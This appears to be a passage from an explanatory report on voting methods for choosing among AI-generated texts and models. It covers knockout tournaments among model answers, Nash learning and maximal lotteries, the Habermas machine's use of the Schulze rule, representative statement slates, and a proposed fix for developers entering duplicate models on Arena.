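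Even without a cycle, the result can depend on the sample. Gordienko and colleagues took the cases where accuracy, time and length gave a transitive ranking of the models, and recalculated the metrics on random resamples of the test questions. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1 percent of resamples, and the full ranking stayed the same in 75.6 percent.

They also examined 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning results. Majority preference was transitive in 40 of them. In another 21 it was not, but one model still beat all the others. The remaining 19 had no such model, though in 18 of those the top cycle left out some of the models. Counting every failure of transitivity would therefore have overstated how often there was no winner by a factor of about two.

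The results are similar when whole tasks are treated as voters. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compared eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games. No two games produced the same ranking of the programs, yet the majorities produced a clear winner and an almost complete ranking, with a single tie between two programs in the middle.

They also ranked 25 language models from 2023 on eight practical tasks, such as using a database and shopping online. Their method computes a maximal lottery, removes every model that has a positive probability, and repeats the calculation with the rest. Each of the top six models, led by GPT-4, beat every model ranked below it. The first lottery that mixed several models, a sign of a cycle or a tie, came at seventh place, so it would not affect anyone who wanted only the best model.

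## Experiments and systems that choose among generated texts

Several systems already generate texts and compare them to choose one or a few. Most of their designers wanted better exam answers, language models that reflect people's preferences, or statements that a divided group could accept, rather than a majority winner. But each system has a generator, a source of comparisons and a rule for choosing, so we can check whether the earlier guarantees apply to it.

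### Knockouts between answers

In *Simple and Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) use a knockout tournament to make a language model more reliable on questions that have a right answer. The model writes N solutions to a problem. The algorithm pairs them at random, asks the same model K times which solution in each pair is better, and sends the one with more votes to the next round. The last solution left is the answer.

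The proof makes two assumptions. The model must write a correct solution with some probability p<sub>gen</sub> above zero. When it compares a correct solution with an incorrect one, it must also pick the correct one with probability at least p<sub>comp</sub>, which has to exceed one half. The probability of a wrong final answer is then at most

(1 − p<sub>gen</sub>)<sup>N</sup> + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × e<sup>−2K(p<sub>comp</sub> − 0.5)²</sup>.

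The first term is the chance that none of the N solutions is correct. The second comes from tracking one correct solution through the knockout. If it meets another correct solution, a correct one advances whatever the result. If it meets an incorrect one, the K comparisons favor the incorrect one with probability at most e<sup>−2K(p<sub>comp</sub> − 0.5)²</sup>. This path includes at most one contest per round, and errors in other contests don't matter.

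Suppose one solution in ten is correct and the model picks a correct solution over an incorrect one 60 percent of the time. Then 37 solutions, with 275 comparisons per contest, keep the risk of a wrong answer below 5 percent, for a total of about 9,900 comparisons. A second theorem shows that adding solutions is enough even if K, the number of comparisons per contest, stays fixed, but this can be very inefficient. With one comparison per contest, the theorem's formula gives 26 rounds for the same reliability, starting with 67 million solutions.

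The proof also applies when no text is objectively correct, as when a library board chooses its Sunday hours. It requires only a group of texts, each of which beats every text outside the group by some minimum margin. If random voters make the comparisons instead of the model, the same 9,900 answers are enough to find a member of such a group, provided that the group makes up a tenth of the generator's distribution D and each member beats every outside text by at least 60 to 40.

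On a finite list, the top cycle is the smallest group of this kind, ignoring the size of the margins. For the town choosing when to start its 24-hour reading, the only such group is the full set of starting times, so the theorem guarantees nothing about which time wins. This case cannot arise for exam questions, because correct answers are assumed to beat incorrect ones.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 45 to 55 percent as N grew to 64 with a mixture of two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. On a harder subset, the reasoning model QwQ-32B improved from 60 to 72 percent with 16 solutions. These models are now outdated, so the gains from selection are more informative than the scores.

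The knockout also did better than plurality voting, which chooses the most common answer. The mixture was more accurate with a knockout among eight solutions than with a plurality vote among 64, even though the knockout took fewer calls to the models. If a model gives the correct answer 45 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 46 percent, taking more samples makes a plurality vote more likely to choose the wrong answer. Plurality voting also requires answers that repeat exactly, which long texts almost never do.

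The theorem guarantees accuracy approaching 100 percent only for problems that satisfy both assumptions. When the researchers selected problems that appeared to satisfy them and ran the knockout again, the mixture gained about 25 percentage points. On another test, all the models improved with more solutions in engineering, while in philosophy the gains depended on the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that comparing two arguments side by side helps a model find errors in reasoning, but doesn't supply facts it never learned. Repeating the comparison doesn't help if a model consistently prefers a particular wrong answer.

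They also propose a league, in which each solution faces several random opponents and the one with the highest average win rate is chosen. This method can tolerate some comparisons that consistently favor the wrong solution. With 16 solutions, accuracy rose by eight points, and four or five opponents per solution worked about as well as all 15. The theorem's guarantee requires far more solutions. If correct solutions lead incorrect ones by 0.1 in average win rate, the formula requires about 11,300 solutions, each compared about 11,300 times, to limit the risk of choosing an incorrect one to 5 percent.

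If voters replaced the model, the league would estimate each text's Borda score instead of identifying a majority winner. This score is the text's average share of the vote against random draws from D, so rivals that the generator produces more often count for more. In the earlier example, where 51 percent rank three drafts a, b, c and 49 percent rank them b, c, a, a large enough league would choose b, while a sufficiently reliable knockout would choose a. The two methods can therefore choose different texts for the same group of voters, even though they perform almost equally well on exam questions.

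### Training a model towards the lottery

Selection at answer time must be repeated for each prompt. The alternative is to train the generator so that its ordinary answers already follow the desired distribution. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a score to people's comparisons and train the model to write high-scoring answers. As noted earlier, these scores follow the Borda count when the pairs are evenly sampled, so they can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first.

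In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which does without scores. It treats a language model as a policy π, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and sets it against an opposing policy π′. If P(a ≻ b) is the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b, the objective is

max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>π′</sub> Σ<sub>a,b</sub> π(a) P(a ≻ b) π′(b).

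The best policy is the one that does best against its strongest opponent. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out that finding this policy means solving the voting game behind maximal lotteries, with answers as the alternatives. They prove that the solution is a maximal lottery over all texts up to a fixed length if people who are indifferent between two answers choose between them at random.

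Their experiments used copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and a prompt asking for a favourite colour, with red, green and blue as the only options. The researchers simulated 2,048 comparisons from each population. They trained one copy with RLHF and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a method from the same family as Nash learning.

| Simulated population | Answers after RLHF | Answers after self-play |
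|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | red, nearly always | blue, nearly always |
| The same five people, with green removed | blue, nearly always | blue, nearly always |
| Three people whose majorities form a cycle | one colour, always | each colour about a third of the time |

In the first population, blue beats both rivals by 3 votes to 2, but red has the higher Borda count, with 7 pairwise votes to blue's 6. Without green, red loses the 5 votes it won against green, and blue leads 3 to 2.

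The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because with three equal majorities the lottery is uniform whether the payoff counts margins, cubed margins or only wins, and a model that still had no preference among the colours would also give each one a third of the time. A cycle with unequal majorities would be a better test. For the earlier electorate of 100 residents, the correct probabilities are 50, 10 and 40 percent, which a model would be very unlikely to produce by accident.

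The second row is also specific to the example. Removing green leaves the lottery unchanged because blue is the Condorcet winner either way. In the third row's cycle, removing green would leave only red and blue, and red's probability would rise from one third to one because a majority prefers red to blue. Maximal lotteries are independent of irrelevant alternatives only in a more technical, probabilistic sense.

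The experiments show that self-play can move a real language model to the right lottery when there are three one-word answers. Each pair of colours received about 680 simulated votes, so sampling noise was unlikely to hide a 60 to 40 majority. With 16 texts, the same 2,048 votes would give only about 17 per pair, and with freely written answers most pairs would never appear in the data. Training on freely written answers therefore has to rely on a model that predicts P(a ≻ b), and the theorem applies to the preferences that model predicts.

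The theorem covers every opposing text up to the length limit, but a model trained against its own answers is compared only with texts it generates. Even a successful training run therefore supports a guarantee mainly against texts the model is likely to generate.

### The Habermas machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the Habermas machine with real groups as the electorate. The 5,734 participants were from the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. Each member privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system then drafted statements intended to win the whole group's endorsement.

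The system contains two fine-tuned language models. One writes drafts, and the other uses each member's opinion to predict how she would rank them. According to Chooi and colleagues, each simulated election selects one of 16 drafts based on these predictions, and the members then rank four such winners themselves. Both stages use the same voting rule. Members then write criticisms of the chosen statement, the system drafts revisions, and the group votes again.

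#### How the Schulze rule works

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise it compares chains of majority wins. The strength of a chain is the size of its smallest majority, and x ranks above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain from y to x.

Among the 100 residents, x beats y by 70 to 30, y beats z by 75 to 25, and z beats x by 55 to 45. Although x loses directly to z, it reaches z through y by a chain of strength 70. The only chain from z to x is the direct win, with strength 55, so x ranks above z. It also ranks above y, because x reaches y with strength 70, while y reaches x only through z, with strength 55. So x is the Schulze winner, but the maximal lottery would choose it only half the time.

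In a group of five, a majority has three, four or five votes, so the majorities in a cycle are often equal. The method then produces a tie, as it would for the library board's three drafts. If five people ranked four statements at random, about 14 percent of groups would have no Condorcet winner. This should happen less often in real groups, since people tend to agree about which statements are badly written.

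Tessler and colleagues chose a rule with this property so that near-identical drafts wouldn't split the vote. Strictly, the property covers only clones, meaning drafts that every voter ranks next to each other. Chooi and colleagues call it brittle for this reason, and cite an election in which drafts that were almost clones affected the Schulze result.

#### What 16 drafts can guarantee

A draft that beats the other 15 in its batch probably also beats most of what the generator would have written. The earlier union bound, m(1 − ε)<sup>m−1</sup>, shows how much. Setting it to 10 percent gives the following guarantees:

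| Drafts compared | Share of D that a draft beating all the others also beats, with 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | at least 29% |
| 16 | at least 71% |
| 32 | at least 83% |
| 64 | at least 90% |
| 143 | at least 95% |

For the 16 drafts, the figure is 71 percent, but this refers to predicted votes. Suppose the model predicts each member's preference between two drafts correctly 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. The predicted majority is then right 65 percent of the time when the group actually splits 3 to 2, 85 percent when it splits 4 to 1, and 94 percent when it is unanimous. A draft predicted to beat most of D could therefore beat much less of it in the members' actual votes.

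The final vote has no prediction errors because the members rank the four statements themselves. But a statement that beats only three others supports a guarantee of just 29 percent, and that percentage refers to the distribution of simulated election winners, not to D. A typical simulated winner should be better than an ordinary draft, so beating 29 percent of such winners may be a stronger result than beating 29 percent of D. Majorities can cycle, though, so a statement that beats strong opponents may still lose to weak ones.

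The four simulated elections use 64 drafts in total. One election among all 64 could support a guarantee of 90 percent, but it would leave the whole choice to predicted votes. Splitting the drafts into four batches lets the members choose among four winners. If each batch has a draft that beats the other 15, the bound for all four winners at once is 65 percent of D, still under predicted preferences, so it applies to whichever statement the members choose.

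Generating more drafts would take none of the members' time, since a model ranks them, and 143 drafts would raise the simulated guarantee to 95 percent. But a larger search also finds more drafts that the model overrates. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem with imperfect verifiers of exam answers, where accuracy can fall as the number of candidate answers grows.

These percentages don't account for a good compromise that the generator rarely writes. A text that appears once in 100 draws on average has a 53 percent chance of being missing from all 64 drafts. According to the essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the system prevented exact repeats but had no other mechanism for producing varied drafts. The criticisms help because they change the prompt, which changes the distribution of revised drafts.

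#### What the participants preferred

The comparison with human mediators involved 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus by writing statements the group liked. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Its statements were about 21 words longer on average, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were trained but weren't professionals. In the full procedure the machine revises its statement after criticism, but in this comparison neither the machine nor the mediators did.

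The 56 percent figure pools preferences across groups, so it doesn't show how many groups had a majority that preferred the machine's statement. It also compares the chosen statement with one written by a person, whereas the guarantee concerns new drafts from the same generator. To test the guarantee, researchers could ask a group to compare its winning statement with, for example, 20 new drafts. Five members could do this in a single session, and the result would show directly how much the predicted votes had missed.

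*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* provides evidence that choosing among drafts matters. When researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. A fairly small model trained on people's ratings also did better at this task than a prompted version of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

In three sets of groups, participants also preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. To check that they weren't merely rewarding their own effort, the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote criticisms but only some of the new drafts used them. Participants ranked those drafts above the others.

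Agreement within groups also rose during the sessions, by about eight points on average. The researchers measured it as the difference between the percentages of a group who agreed and disagreed with a position, so an 80–20 split scores 60 points. In the first set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. There was no such increase among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. In an assembly of 200 people selected to represent the UK population, agreement increased about as much as in the mediated groups.

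These effects come from the whole process, so they can't be credited to the Schulze rule. In an exploratory analysis, convergence was similar in rounds where people preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that reading a good common statement may be enough to produce it.

Minorities fared better than the rule guarantees. They made up 29 percent of groups on average. The researchers used text embeddings to estimate how much each side had influenced the statement, and minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first version and 0.36 after criticism. But these are averages over many groups, so they don't guarantee the minority in any particular group similar influence.

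The predictions could also lead to unequal treatment. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that a model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. Each person would still have one vote in the simulated election, but these people's votes would be more likely to go to a draft they don't prefer.

### Short lists that represent everyone

The Habermas machine is designed to find one statement for the whole group. Generative social choice, as Fish and colleagues developed it, instead produces a slate of k statements that represents the range of opinion. It uses two kinds of query. A discriminative query predicts how well a statement represents a particular person. A generative query takes a set of people and a number r, and returns the statement that maximizes the satisfaction of the r-th most satisfied person in the set.

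With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The process can first request the statement that maximises the satisfaction of the 20th most satisfied person. It then assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it best, removes them, and repeats these steps with the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

The result satisfies balanced justified representation, which means that no group of 20 or more people are all assigned statements that satisfy them below some level θ when a single statement could satisfy every one of them to at least θ. Suppose such a group existed. Just before the process removed its first member, the whole group was still present, so some statement would have satisfied at least 20 of the remaining people to level θ. The query must therefore have returned a statement that also did this, and the person removed was among the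 20 who liked it best. Her satisfaction was then at least θ, which contradicts the assumption.

This guarantee covers every possible statement, including those a language model would almost never write. But a real model can only approximate the generative query.

Random draws can replace it if the guarantee is limited to D. The following version was derived for this report. For each of the five requests, it draws 459 fresh texts and keeps the one that scores best. For each request, the probability is above 99 percent that at most 1 percent of D would have scored better. Over all five requests, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the statements any overlooked group could use as a valid objection make up at most 5 percent of D. This takes about 2,300 draws and 138,000 predictions of how satisfied a person would be, which is feasible for a computer but not for a panel of volunteers. The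 guarantee still assumes that those predictions are correct.

The original query is also limited in practice because its prompt must describe everyone in the set. Fish and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about preferences, any process with their guarantee needs either prompts that grow in proportion to the population or exponentially many queries. If preferences have a sufficiently simple structure, as measured by VC dimension, random samples of people are enough and the prompts can stay the same length.

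In the pilot, 100 US residents gave their opinions on abortion policy, which were condensed into five statements. A new sample of 100 residents then rated the statements, and the researchers matched these residents to the statements in groups of equal size. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The margin of error on the 84 percent is about seven points.

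This is good evidence that five generated statements can cover most people's views on a divisive subject, but it doesn't show that any of the five would win a majority against a sixth. In the earlier example with five equal camps, the process would return the five favourites, each of which loses to the compromise d.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, allow for errors in the queries. A prediction may be off by a limited amount, and a generated statement may have less support than the best one, satisfy its supporters less, or be shorter than the length limit requires. As these errors grow, the guarantee gradually weakens. It may protect only larger groups, or allow a larger gap between what a group gets and what it could have had. The process can be run without knowing the size of the errors in advance.

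A word limit also replaces the fixed number of statements. If 100 people share 100 words, a statement of 20 words needs 20 supporters. If nine people out of ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, a slate that gives each opinion one short statement represents everybody, but a reader would think the group was evenly divided. The balanced version of the guarantee requires nine tenths of the space to go to the majority's opinion.

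Their system, PROSE, uses GPT-4o for both kinds of query and needs only people's texts and a target length. They tested it on four datasets drawn from drug reviews and a discussion of city improvements on Polis, a platform where people submit statements and vote on one another's. PROSE did better than four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

That comparison can show that PROSE finds better slates than its rivals, but not how close it comes to the best possible slate. The theorem defines the generator's error relative to the best statement anyone could write, and nobody can list all statements to find it. Researchers can check a prediction by asking the person it is about, but they can detect a generation error only by finding a better statement. The guarantee therefore depends on an error they can never fully measure.

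### Entering the same model twice

The repetition discussed so far comes from generators producing the same text more than once. In public rankings of language models, developers can also create repetition on purpose. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* studies this on LMArena, now called Arena, which ranks models by Bradley–Terry scores fitted to visitors' votes.

The analysis assumes that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so there are no cycles and unlimited votes would produce the correct ranking. Entering copies of a model still helps, because each copy collects its own votes and may rank higher by chance. If 20 equally good models compete, each has a 5 percent chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies of its model and the other 19 models are entered once, that developer's chance rises to 5 in 24, or about 21 percent.

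A copy also changes the competition for everyone else, which could help or hurt its developer. The central theorem shows that with enough models and votes, this effect becomes small enough that another copy is worth entering. The result requires that the model have a real chance of winning a ranking its developer cares about, and that the developer not already be almost certain to win it.

Leading models are so close that chance can affect which one comes out ahead. When the paper appeared in 2026, the top model on Arena won only 58 percent of its contests with the model in 20th place. If 30 people compared those two, the weaker one would win a majority about 14 percent of the time. Arena's scores combine votes against many opponents, so they are more reliable than a single contest, but several models often have nearly the same score.

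The researchers treated Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true quality and simulated new votes. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. Gains tended to be larger in categories with 30 or fewer votes per pair. The simulations show how much a developer could gain, but not how many developers have tried adding copies. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, researchers entered identical copies on the real site. One copy finished several places above another, although their margins of error overlapped.

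This problem also affects clone-proof voting rules when the votes are noisy. Suppose two ideas are equally popular and a generator writes 15 versions of one and one version of the other. If random errors alone decide which of the 16 texts comes first, the repeated idea wins 15 times out of 16. The Schulze rule would not prevent this, because the errors separate the copies in the recorded rankings, so they no longer look like clones. Errors in the Habermas machine's predicted votes could have the same effect.

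The proposed remedy, called You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own entries before the votes come in. A model's final score can't exceed the score of any entry that its developer ranked above it. If a developer ranks copy A above copy B, and A scores 1,450 while B scores 1,462, both end up with 1,450. To benefit from B's higher score, the developer would have had to predict that B would be the lucky copy.

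The mechanism doesn't need to recognise copies, which developers could disguise with small changes. The paper proves that, with enough models and votes, entering each distinct model once is close to the best strategy. If developers rank their models correctly, the correction never increases the largest error in the scores.

Developers may have reasons to rank their own models incorrectly. Suppose a company has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one, and cares mainly about winning the category for open models. An unlucky score for the closed model would lower the open model's score too, so the company might list the open model first. The paper suggests applying the correction separately within each category, or only to models whose scores are too close to distinguish.

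No developer ranks generated paraphrases, but a library board could get a similar effect by grouping drafts that make the same proposal and choosing one wording from each group before anyone votes. Each proposal would then have only one chance to do well by luck, although someone would have to decide which differences in wording matter.
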